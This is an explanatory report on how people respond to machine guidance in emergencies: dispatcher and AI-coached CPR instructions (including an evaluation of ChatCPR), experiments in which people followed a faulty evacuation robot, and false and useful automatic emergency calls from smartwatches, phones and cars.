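Emphasizing the depth instruction does not seem to make it more effective. Van Tulder and colleagues (2014) tried repeating "push down firmly 5 cm" every 20 seconds, and also telling people that it was very important to do so every time. Neither version worked better than saying it once, although with eight people in each group the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

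### When more guidance costs time

A longer script can delay the first compression and still lead to more compressions overall. Birkenes and colleagues (2014) compared a standard script with one in which the dispatcher had the caller switch on the speakerphone and clear obstacles, then coached continuously. The second group started compressions after 144 seconds instead of 84, but then had their hands off the chest for only 12 seconds in total, against 64 in the standard group. By the end of the test, they had given more compressions (1,000 against 870).

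The Thai students' behaviour suggests why the dispatcher's presence matters. Many paused until the dispatcher confirmed that they should act, and most stopped compressing when the dispatcher briefly fell silent. Beginners apparently interpret silence on the line as an instruction to wait.

Other kinds of guidance have delayed CPR for less benefit. *Exploration of the impact of a voice activated decision support system (VADSS)* reports a randomized trial of an aid that gave spoken prompts and showed video clips of each technique. The trial involved 31 people, each working with a second "bystander" on a simulated arrest. Those with the aid followed the guidelines more closely in some respects: 94% told their partner to use the correct ratio of compressions to breaths, compared with 27% of those without it. But they took 159.5 seconds to begin compressions, compared with 78.2 seconds for the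 others. In both groups, more than 70% of the time passed without anyone pressing on the chest, so the better technique applied to very few compressions.

The case for live video is stronger, because it lets the dispatcher see mistakes. Bang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, randomly assigned 90 South Korean students to use a defibrillator on a manikin with no call, a voice call or a video call. They gave the shock after 84.2 seconds with no call, 93.6 with voice and 106.7 with video. Video added about 22 seconds compared with no call, nearly as much as a power button adds compared with a lid that switches the defibrillator on.

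The students on a video call were slower, but all 30 completed the researchers' checklist, compared with 13 on a voice call and eight on their own. The gain came mostly from attaching the pads correctly, which was scored from 0 to 2. The video group averaged 1.97, the voice group 0.73 and the unguided group 0.77. The dispatcher on the voice call tried to help with the pads in 21 of 30 cases, with no visible effect on the average. Some students confused the patient's left and right. A fast shock through badly placed pads may achieve nothing, so the video group may well have done best despite being slower. However, an assistant held the phone for them, whereas a lone bystander would have to prop it up or stop to aim it.

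These trials can support a claim that the guidance caused the delay, at least on a manikin, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. The evidence from real patients is weaker. Some AEDs give continuous spoken feedback on the user's compressions. *Inverse Association Between Bystander Use of Audiovisual Feedback* (Obling, Hassager and colleagues, 2022) examined 325 cardiac arrests around Copenhagen in which a bystander had used an AED. The heart was beating again on arrival at hospital in 33% of patients whose AED had given this feedback and in 45% of the others. After 30 days, 27% and 31% were alive, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

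This result does not show that feedback harmed people, because nobody assigned the devices at random. AEDs with feedback presumably also differ from those without it in their other prompts, their pause lengths and where owners install them. Obling and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, heart rhythm and location, but not for everything that might matter. By contrast, *The Role of Different Feedback Devices in the Survival of Patients*, a meta-analysis, found 26% higher odds of the heart restarting when rescuers had audiovisual feedback, but no clear effect on patients' neurological condition afterwards. Among ambulance crews, *Association of Real-Time Feedback and Cardiopulmonary-Resuscitation Quality* (2023) linked feedback to better compressions but not to more survivors, so a manufacturer cannot assume from better compressions on a manikin that more patients will live.

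### ChatCPR: a better script from an AI

ChatCPR is an AI agent that coaches a bystander through CPR. Its developers published their results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026 and released the system for anyone to use. They judged instructions against a 27-item checklist with two levels. The first level covers the core steps, such as where to press and how fast. The second covers everything that would give the patient the best chance, such as letting the chest rise fully and sending for an AED.

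UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that researchers first tested general-purpose models in five simulated emergencies, with patients from toddlers to pensioners. The models averaged 90% on the core steps, ranging from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Grok and Claude, and 70% on the more demanding steps. Newer versions may well do better. The team then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials, revised it to correct the failures they had seen, and scored it at 100% in the same scenarios. This shows that the corrections worked, but it is little evidence of how ChatCPR would perform in new situations.

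In a more informative test, assessors compared ChatCPR's instructions with those of dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls that the researchers had not used before. The assessors didn't know which instructions were which. ChatCPR covered 100% of the core steps and 98.9% of the fuller list, while the dispatchers covered 84.5% and 62.8%. John Ayers, one of the researchers, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that ChatCPR's only miss was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order. Dispatchers most often fell short on checking whether the patient was responsive and on explaining how to do compressions.

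These scores measure only the instructions, not what bystanders do with them. The callers on the recordings were responding to the dispatcher and never heard ChatCPR, so nobody knows whether they would have understood it, kept up with it or started CPR sooner.

A checklist also rewards completeness, which is not always what a caller needs. It gives the same credit for a point made in five words or fifty, and deducts nothing for the time each extra instruction takes. An instruction to press 5 cm deep would presumably earn the mark for depth, although about two in three of Kim's participants could not do this. A dispatcher who skips an item may have forgotten it or heard that the caller was already doing it.

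The comparison also included no arrests that dispatchers had missed, because the dispatcher gave CPR instructions in all 12 calls. Ayers estimates that dispatchers need about 75 seconds to recognise an arrest and that compressions begin nearly three minutes into the call. An AI coach could save many lives by shortening that time, but this comparison did not test whether it can.

Chatbots can also make mistakes in parts of the call other than compressions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review, describes an experiment in which Birkun had an older chatbot, Microsoft's New Bing, act as the dispatcher. When the bystander was unsure whether the patient was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten runs. ChatCPR is built far more carefully, and its developers want it to work alongside dispatchers and connect to the existing 911 service. They also call for trials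 in real emergencies and for clarity on whether the laws that protect rescuers cover AI coaching. No trial with live laypeople appears to have been published since.

A useful first trial could use manikins instead of real patients. Researchers could randomly assign untrained adults, including older ones, to ChatCPR or a dispatcher, then measure the time to the first compression, the compression depth and the pauses.

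### Rules for instructions that people hear once

The experiments support some fairly specific advice for anyone who writes such a script, whether a person or a machine will read it out.

1. Ask for a movement or an observation, and avoid asking for a verdict or a measurement. If the system needs a judgement, it should get the caller to report what they see and draw the conclusion itself.
2. Make every instruction before the first compression earn its place. Eisenberg Chavez and colleagues (2013) found that telling callers to remove the patient's clothing delayed compressions from 79 seconds to 109 without making them any better. The chest has to be bare for an AED, so that instruction can wait until one arrives.
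3. Test each cut as well as each addition. A shorter script may lose the few words that put the hands in the right place, and nobody will notice if the only measure is speed.
4. Keep talking after the caller has started. Corrections and encouragement cost little at that point, as long as the caller can listen and press at the same time.
5. Check what a new cue does to the rest of the task. When Park and colleagues (2013) played a metronome to callers, 32% kept the correct rate, compared with 5% of those who heard spoken encouragement. But in the metronome group a median of 69% of compressions were shallower than 38 mm, against 16% in the other.
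6. Use video where the dispatcher needs to see something, such as the position of the pads, and where a second person can hold the phone. A caller who is alone should begin compressions first.

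## Stress and obedience: people who followed a faulty robot

Callers who wait for a dispatcher's instructions and bystanders who copy the pictures on an AED rely on guidance that is usually right. A harder case is when a machine that has already proved unreliable gives a frightened person wrong instructions. In 2016, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a test of this using a robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm.

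### The robot in the smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It led some volunteers directly to the room, but with others it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

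Each volunteer then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in a different direction and marked with exit signs.

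All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, as Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other failures on smaller groups:

| What the robot did | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room | 13 | All followed |
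| Went to the wrong room and circled | 13 | All followed |
| Broke down, as an experimenter told them | 5 | All followed |
| "Immobilized robot" | 5 | Apparently all followed it or stood by it |
| Pointed to a dark room during the fire | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stayed with the robot, 2 did neither |

Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give the sizes of most groups in the table. Computerworld reports the five who followed the broken robot, and Larson's *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots* gives the breakdown for the dark room, where furniture blocked the entrance. The entry for the immobilized robot is inferred from Wagner's *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), which reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail followed it or stood by it. The other two were presumably the two in the last row.

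That total combines two behaviours that would matter differently in a fire. The two people who stayed beside the robot failed to leave, but they were not obeying it, because it was pointing somewhere else. The main result of "all 26" counts only people who left the conference room. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people started the main experiment, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more never left the room.

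The groups were also very small. A result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%, and a result of four out of six with a rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

### Other reasons to follow

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several objections that the researchers themselves raised. Participants may have known that they were not in danger. Young students may be unusually trusting of technology. Some people may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. The last possibility seems the most serious, because the researchers had told everyone that they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so a participant who followed it may have been obeying the researchers.

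Answers given afterwards support some of these doubts. Participants rated the emergency low for realism, although they reported more confusion. According to Wagner's 2018 article, several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. The robot pointed to an actual exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the participants had come through. People tend to leave a building by the door they entered and may ignore a nearer emergency exit, so a robot that overcomes this habit could save lives. The participants could not have known that the back exit was no better. The dark room is a fairer test of bad judgement, but only six people took it.

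Most participants reported noticing the robot's earlier mistakes, but many did not notice the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. Wagner concludes that they may not have realised they had a choice, in which case "trust" is the wrong word for what they did. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but he suspects they inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. In terms of the four tasks of oversight, these people failed at noticing, so they never judged between two exits.

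Stress may not be necessary for this kind of compliance. In an experiment by Booth and colleagues that Wagner describes, a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. They did not know they were in an experiment, and there was no smoke or alarm. Groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Holding a door for a robot is a smaller act of compliance than following one through smoke, but the result weakens the case that fear produced the obedience at Georgia Tech. Robinette and colleagues had no calm comparison group, so they could not measure the effect of stress.

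### When people stop following

In simulations, people are much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes. Wagner's 2018 article reports online experiments in which participants steered a character through a maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. In one version, they earned up to a dollar extra for getting out quickly. In another, the researchers told them they would survive only if they found the exit in time. After one bad experience with the robot, participants' use of it fell by 30% in the money version and by 50% in the survival version. People in the survival version were also 15.1% less likely to follow it initially.

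So an imagined emergency made people more careful. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing how danger affects reliance on a machine, and its result is the opposite of what the usual reading of the Georgia Tech result would predict. But a countdown for a character on a screen probably causes little fear.

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a larger simulation with 480 people, 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by an obviously roundabout route. Then an emergency began, with 40 seconds to get out. In some conditions the robot led the way to an exit, and in others a series of stationary robots pointed towards it. Half of the participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The percentages show how many followed the robot:

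| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

The drop from 75% to 60% could be chance in groups of this size, but the drop from 45% to 12% is much too large for that. A mistake seems to matter most when people have other guidance to turn to. The participants at Georgia Tech largely lacked it, since few of them noticed the signs. Some people in the maze experiments similarly said they used a robot they distrusted because bad guidance seemed better than none.

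Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions another team's evacuation exercise in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner repeated in a 2024 talk the claim that people overtrust robots in emergencies. Given the exercise's result, that claim seems too general, and obedience varies greatly with what else people can see.

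The robot's mistake may have mattered so little in the staged fire because people felt they were in real danger. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that this feeling may increase overtrust, perhaps because people in risky situations shift responsibility to the machine. This is plausible, but the staged fire also differed from the simulations in other ways: it used a physical robot, and its participants were student volunteers instead of paid online workers. According to Wagner's 2021 article, physical experiments meant to check the simulation results have had mixed success.

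A robot can also regain people's trust without becoming any more reliable. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot apologised for an earlier mistake, promised to do better or gave a further reason to follow it. All three worked if the message came when the robot asked for trust again, but not if it came straight after the mistake. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found, in another simulation, that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot when the crowd was going elsewhere. Designers can use a well-timed message to stop people ignoring good directions, but the same message would also make bad directions more persuasive.

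### Attention and working memory under stress

Acute stress is the body's short-term response to a threat. It raises levels of cortisol and dopamine, which change how the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and control, responds during learning. *Learning in a crisis moment* (McGaffick, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that the effects differ between people and tasks. In one study, stressed people learned better from feedback that pointed to a good outcome, but in another, stress impaired learning to act. A designer therefore cannot count on a frightened person to learn a device by trial and error, even if there were time.

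Stress may also narrow attention. Wagner's 2018 article suggests that people in an emergency may focus on the most obvious way out and ignore the others. It also cites earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. Narrowed attention would explain why so few participants noticed the exit sign. But a calm visitor might also have missed it, because a brightly lit robot was waving its arms in the hallway.

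*Working memory* holds the few pieces of information a person is using at the moment, such as the last instruction and their place in a sequence. In the standard model, one part handles sounds and words and another handles images and positions. Two tasks interfere when they use the same part. A voice explaining a picture can therefore work better than a caption, because reading competes with visualising. Adding a second channel does not help if the combined message is too long or complicated, as the trials of CPR instructions also showed.

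### Panic, delay and freezing

Panic seems to be the least common of these reactions to an emergency, though people often expect it. Nayyar and Wagner cite research by Kuligowski, who found that panic rarely occurs and that people tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm, orderly way.

Delay is much more common. Many people typically respond to a fire alarm by assuming it is false and doing nothing, according to Wagner's 2021 article. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Even those who take an alarm seriously often look for information first, which can be sensible but takes time.

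Freezing is harder to count, because an observer can't easily tell a person who cannot move from one who has decided that the alarm is false. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) lists freezing as a possible reaction, along with staying put and following obviously wrong information, but gives no rates. The two people who stayed in the conference room at Georgia Tech, out of the 28 whom the researchers did not exclude, could have done so for either reason. McGaffick and colleagues cite ambulance staff who reported that bystanders helped in only 11% of medical emergencies, but this figure does not measure freezing, since often there will have been nobody nearby or nothing useful to do.

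A machine waiting for a button press cannot distinguish a user who has frozen from one who is undecided. Repeating the question more prominently might help someone who missed it, but it gives a frozen user nothing new to act on.

### Remembering instructions amid noise

McGaffick and colleagues tried to measure how well people take in instructions under stress. They were interested in bystanders who might have to give naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. They gave 157 students at Purdue University a survey with six memory questions. For each question, students heard sounds, saw a picture or both, then answered on the next screen without being able to go back.

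The 78 people in the stressed group answered the questions immediately on a busy campus lawn, while the researchers popped balloons, played loud music, set off phone alarms and staged lightsaber battles. The researchers asked the 79 people in the control group to answer within 24 hours, somewhere quiet. The stressed group averaged 4.13 correct answers and the control group 4.85, a difference of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). Thirteen people in the stressed group answered every question correctly, compared with 26 in the control group.

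The gap between the stressed and control groups was largest on a question that combined several steps. Participants had to match four pictured buildings to letters, then put the letters in order from the shortest building to the tallest. About 66% of the stressed group got this right, compared with 91% of the control group. Both groups found it easy to identify an instrument from its sound or remember the first in a series of animal noises, with more than 90% answering correctly.

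McGaffick and colleagues conclude that direct instructions, given one at a time, can cancel out the effect of stress. The advice is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The two questions that were unaffected by the noise may just have been easier. Neither required a sequence, and with only two questions of each type, the trial cannot separate the effect of an instruction's form from that of its difficulty.

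The comparison between the groups is weak too. Balloons and music are distracting, but nobody on the lawn feared for their life or anyone else's. The researchers recorded only answers and background details, so they could not tell how stressed anyone felt. The control group was unsupervised, so a student at home could have written things down.

The trial was also only partly randomized. The researchers mixed the two kinds of survey invitation and handed them out in stack order, but only 34 of the 128 people with a control invitation completed the survey. The researchers then recruited 45 more through student group chats, so more than half of the final control group had not been randomly assigned. The groups differed in gender balance, with 53 men among the 78 stressed participants and 28 among the 79 controls. Students who choose to complete a survey at home may also be more careful than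 those who stop for sweets and music.

At most, the result suggests that a noisy setting makes people forget some of what they have just seen or heard. It does not support treating the share of perfect scores as the share of bystanders who would succeed, because a real device can repeat an instruction and a person giving naloxone does not have to remember six unrelated things.

### Too much compliance and too little

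The stage of the emergency and the other cues available seem to affect obedience at least as much as stress does, and these experiments do not show that stress always makes people obey machines more. People are likely to comply too little at the start, when an alarm has sounded but nobody is sure that it means anything, or when the machine is far away or other people are doing something else. They are likely to comply too much once they have accepted that they must act and see one conspicuous guide with an official label. An office worker might ignore an alarm for five minutes and then follow the first robot that points down a corridor.

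The implications for advice from AI systems are less clear. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians in a simulated task with advice from a robot. Their first experiment found no difference between a robot that was physically present and one on a screen. A machine may therefore not need a body to be persuasive, which matters for chatbots and phone apps. However, the experiment did not compare frightened people with calm ones.

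A direct test would randomly assign people to a calm or a stressful version of the same task and give both groups the same advice, some of it wrong. Researchers would count separately how often people accepted bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. They would also record how long people took and how many did nothing.

Real stress is hard to produce in an experiment. Wagner explains in a 2021 article that people must believe they may be in danger to have a fight-or-flight response. Participants know they are in an experiment, ethics boards limit how far researchers can frighten them, and a convincing fake emergency could cause injuries if someone panicked. At a university, word of the deception also spreads within days.

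Virtual reality is a partial solution. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues) describes a simulated university building in which a gunman attacks after a robot guide has made two obvious navigation errors. Beforehand, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere and use any exit, which answers the objection that people at Georgia Tech felt obliged to follow their robot. In one condition, the robot then announces the emergency and switches itself off, so the researchers can see what people do without guidance. In the others, it gives bad advice and finally leads them towards the gunman. The team was also adding suits that deliver electrical stimulation, to make simulated injuries hurt. Even so, participants have agreed to take part and know they can take the headset off.

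Until better evidence exists, a manufacturer should not expect fear to make users more vigilant, or a robot's earlier malfunction to deter them from following it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Robinette and colleagues found that people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some continued. They concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Perfection is unrealistic, so the machine needs a way to detect its own faults and withdraw its directions. Robinette told Larson that the team still had to work out how a robot could communicate that message in a noisy, chaotic building.

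## Watches and phones that call for help when the user does not answer

Someone who does nothing in front of a robot guide may be afraid, unsure or sensibly waiting. Silence is more informative when a watch has just lost its wearer's pulse, because a person whose heart has stopped cannot answer. Google relies on this in Loss of Pulse Detection, introduced with the Pixel Watch 3 in 2024. If the watch finds no pulse and the wearer does not respond, it calls the emergency services. The wearer is a one-time operator with an unusually small job, stopping the call if nothing is wrong.

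### From the last pulse to the emergency call

The watch shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe three gates that the signal must pass before the wearer notices anything:

1. The pulsing part of the green signal drops suddenly while the motion sensor registers stillness.
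2. A machine-learning model estimates from both signals how likely it is that the pulse has just stopped.
3. The watch switches on extra lights and changes its sensor settings to look for a weak pulse that the first reading missed.

The watch then vibrates and shows a check-in with an "I'm OK" button. The check-in lasts 15 seconds, according to Google's manual, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025). It ends early if the wearer taps the button or the watch detects a pulse or movement, so turning the wrist is enough.

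If the wearer does not respond, the watch adds a loud sound and starts a 20-second countdown. Moving the wrist no longer cancels the call, and the wearer has to tap an X on the screen. After the countdown, the watch places the call and plays a recorded message that gives the location and explains that the watch found no pulse and got no response. Nobody near the watch can hear the message. To speak to the operator, a relative who runs in must stop the recording by tapping another button on a screen they have probably never seen. Google tells wearers who call by accident to stay on the line and explain.

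Shah and Sunshine count purposeful arm movement as an answer because someone without a pulse should not be able to respond. It is also easy for someone half asleep, since people tend to raise a buzzing watch before they read it. The rule may be stricter during the countdown because anyone who shakes the wearer or starts chest compressions also moves the wrist, which should not cancel the call. With the stricter rule, a conscious wearer who waves an arm and goes back to sleep could still end up calling an ambulance.

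In one study, the watch showed its check-in 16 times and responsive wearers cleared 15 of them. If a person in cardiac arrest never answers, silence is about 16 times as likely in a real arrest as in a false alarm, although with so few cases the true ratio could be as low as three. At a loss of 7% to 10% per minute, the 35-second wait lowers the chance of survival by about 4% to 6%, which seems acceptable to prevent most of the false calls.

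A user's failure to answer is weaker evidence of an emergency in some of the situations that mislead the sensor. According to the manual, false alerts can occur when people fall asleep on an arm and cut off its blood supply, or when they take the watch off and it doesn't detect the removal. A sleeper may not feel the vibration, and someone who has taken the watch off can't feel it.

### Simulating a stopped heart

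Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred cardiac arrests by waiting for them would take millions of person-years. Google's researchers started instead with patients who were having an implanted defibrillator tested, a procedure in which doctors briefly put the heart into ventricular fibrillation. The signal at the wrist looked much the same as when an inflated tourniquet cut off the blood supply to a healthy person's arm, so the team could develop and test the detector with tourniquets. Rudrapatna and Gadh (2024) explain in *Loss of Pulse Detection* that, for the most realistic trials, stunt actors wore the tourniquets and then fell over.

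*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 67.23% (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%) when a tourniquet was used to simulate loss of pulse, so the watch missed about one simulated arrest in three. In two further studies, in which people wore the watch in daily life, it made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years. Google's manual reports a sensitivity of 69.3% in one study, and 64.5% after adjusting for how the watch performed when people simulated a collapse.

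A tourniquet cannot reproduce everything about a dying person. For example, someone who gasps or jerks after their heart stops might fail the first gate, which requires stillness. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* partly addresses this problem by testing wrist detection on hospital patients whose circulation really did stop, but they were sedated and immobile, which made the signal cleaner than it would be at home. There were still three false alerts, lasting 57 to 139 seconds.

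A detector that misses a third of cardiac arrests may be tolerable if nobody would otherwise know about any of them. Shah and Sunshine cite figures from Seattle and the surrounding county, where 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. They calculate that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones could save one life. With a detector that catches two in three, it would take about nine unwitnessed arrests to save one life. The number is probably higher, because a watch can only call for help, while a human witness can also start chest compressions.

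Google does not intend the feature for people already at high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease or unexplained fainting. It also excludes people under 22.

### A million wearers

At a rate of one unintended call every 21.67 years, a million watches worn all the time make about 46,000 unintended calls a year, or 126 a day, though the rate sounds negligible to each wearer.

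That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single false call. One call in 21.67 user-years could mean anywhere from about 1,200 to 257,000 calls a year per million wearers. Google's manual reports one false call, presumably the same one, in 7.75 user-years in one of its studies. That rate would be 129,000 calls a year per million wearers. The manual also gives this result as a specificity of 99.965% per day.

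Suppose 500 of the million had an unwitnessed cardiac arrest in a year, which is probably too high for a group without known heart disease. The watch would detect about 336 of them. With 46,000 unintended calls, more than 99 in every 100 calls would be false. With 1,200, more than three in four would still be false.

Public call centres pay for the operators' time and other callers may have to wait longer, while hardly any of the burden falls on the wearer or on Google. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports experts' concern that such features will strain centres already short of staff. Switching the feature on is therefore reasonable for each wearer, who gets all the benefit, even if the calls together exceed what the emergency services can handle well.

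How reliably people cancel matters a lot, but there is little evidence on it beyond the 16 check-ins. *Rationale and design of the BECA project* describes a planned study in which 30 volunteers wear a watch for 10 hours and silence 18 alarms as fast as they can. Some alarms vibrate, some sound and some do both. Comparing these should help designers, but volunteers who expect 18 alarms in a day will probably respond faster than a wearer surprised by a rare check-in.

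### Skiers, roller coasters and mosh pits

Call centres have handled false calls from crash detection for several years. Apple released the feature with the iPhone 14 in September 2022. The phone uses motion sensors, GPS, air pressure and sound to recognise a severe car crash. It then sounds an alarm, and if the user does not cancel within 20 seconds, it calls the emergency number and plays a recorded message that its owner "was in a severe car crash and is not responding".

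Within months, dispatchers near ski resorts were getting many of these calls. The Colorado Sun collected figures from several mountain counties, and 9NEWS's *911 call center inundated with calls from skiers' Apple devices* gives monthly totals for one of them. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* quotes a Minnesota sheriff, and University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022) covers calls from roller coaster riders at an Ohio amusement park.

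| Call centre | Period | Automatic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | One weekend in December 2022 | 71, none an emergency |
| Summit County, Colorado | November, December, January | 111, 338, 524 |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | Per day in ski season | 15 to 20 |
| Grand County, Colorado | Per day in ski season | 20 to 30 |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From 1 December | 155, all false |
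| Warren County, Ohio | 18 September to 9 October 2022 | 12, all from one park |

Only some of these skiers had fallen. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) gives one explanation, which is that the phone registers a chairlift ride as driving and a sudden stop at the bottom of the slope as a crash.

The countdown did not filter out these errors because a skier with a phone deep inside a jacket, or a person on a roller coaster, may not hear or feel the alarm. Silence is good evidence of an emergency only if a healthy user would have noticed the alarm and been able to respond.

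Dispatchers then try to call the phone back, but a skier who missed the alarm will probably miss the call too, so an unanswered call adds little information. heise online's *eCall system* describes an extreme case near the German town of Olsberg, where a lost phone reported an accident, presumably after hitting the ground. Because the owner did not answer, the control centre alerted all the rescue services, who searched the area and found nobody.

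Each unanswered call in Summit County led a deputy to contact the ski patrol, who checked the location. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, told 9NEWS that the volume of calls was "desensitizing us a little bit". She was describing habituation in the trained people who are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In Grand County, dispatchers often decided from the call itself that there was no emergency and did not ring back. This saves time but could eventually leave an injured skier without help.

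Some of the calls are useful. Two iPhones called the dispatch centre in Vail at the same moment after their owners had been in a car crash. In Germany, a watch called for help when an 80-year-old woman fell at home alone, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple and others need to consult emergency services over automatic SOS calls*. The association of emergency services that shared her story also wants manufacturers to consult its members before releasing such features.

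MacRumors (2023) reports that Apple changed the software in late 2022 to reduce false calls and sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day. It is unclear how much the changes helped. Summit County's sheriff saw no drop in calls, and the January total was higher than December's. More skiers and more new phones after Christmas could account for some of the rise.

Before the Download rock festival in 2025, police in Leicestershire asked fans to put their smartwatches in airplane mode before entering a mosh pit. *Download Festival mosh-pit warning after hundreds of 999 calls* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that the force normally handles about 600 emergency calls in a weekend and gets nearly 700 more during the festival, partly because of wearables. Staff try to call back three times for each unwanted call. The police advice can reduce the load, but it requires people to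 remember a feature they may not know they have, and to turn airplane mode off afterwards.

A more specific trigger seems more promising. New car models in the UK since 2018 have had eCall, which dials the emergency number automatically after a serious crash, often when the airbags inflate, or when an occupant presses a button. According to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), about a third of the automatic calls in 2024 were false, compared with about three quarters of those made with the button. The button accounted for more than 85% of all eCalls, and causes of the false ones included confusing controls and demonstrations at car dealers. Airbags rarely inflate without a crash, so an automatic call can be more reliable than one made by an untrained person.

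### Breathing emergencies

In August 2026 Google announced a second feature of this kind, Breathing Emergency Detection. *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026) gives severe pneumonia, accidental overdose and choking as examples of its uses. The watch checks for a sudden drop in blood oxygen in a wearer whose level was recently normal and who is not moving. If it detects one, it vibrates and sounds an alarm. If the wearer does not dismiss the alert within 30 seconds, the watch calls the emergency services.

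In *Google PM says the Pixel Watch 5 is like an 'airbag'* (Tom's Guide, 2026), Jake Sunshine says Google tested the feature in specialised laboratories where staff can safely lower a volunteer's oxygen level. Like the tourniquet, this produces the signal without a real emergency, and the volunteer is awake and expecting it.

Google also had to rule out harmless causes of a low reading. Wearable Technologies' *Health Guardian Features for Fitbit and Pixel Watches* quotes the company as saying that the watch checks for rapid changes in altitude and guards against false alerts from sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Notebookcheck reports that the feature is therefore off while the wearer sleeps. Turning it off during sleep excludes many people who would not hear the alarm, but it could also exclude some who need the feature, since a motion sensor may register someone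 who has overdosed as asleep.

At launch, the feature was available on the Pixel Watch 4 and 5 in 10 European countries but was still awaiting clearance in the United States (Android Authority, *Pixel Watch 5's biggest new safety feature*, 2026).

### Sending a nearby volunteer

A call to the emergency services helps a person in cardiac arrest only if someone reaches them quickly, so several countries use apps or text messages to alert volunteers. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest activates the system, which finds registered volunteers near the patient. Most have taken a CPR course, so they are better prepared than the stranger in the airport, but many will never have treated a real patient.

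The dispatcher has already provisionally judged that this is a cardiac arrest, so the volunteer does not have to recognise it. The volunteer still has to decide whether to go, whether to fetch an AED on the way, and whether they have any chance of arriving before the ambulance. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of public defibrillation, lists the usual obstacles: false alerts, locked buildings, AEDs that are out of reach at night, and volunteers who arrive too late.

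The text-message system in the Dutch region of North Holland North decides whether each volunteer should fetch an AED. It messages up to 30 people within a kilometre, telling two thirds of them to collect an AED and the rest to go straight to the patient. Because it messages so many people, someone can still reach the patient even if most recipients are asleep or at work.

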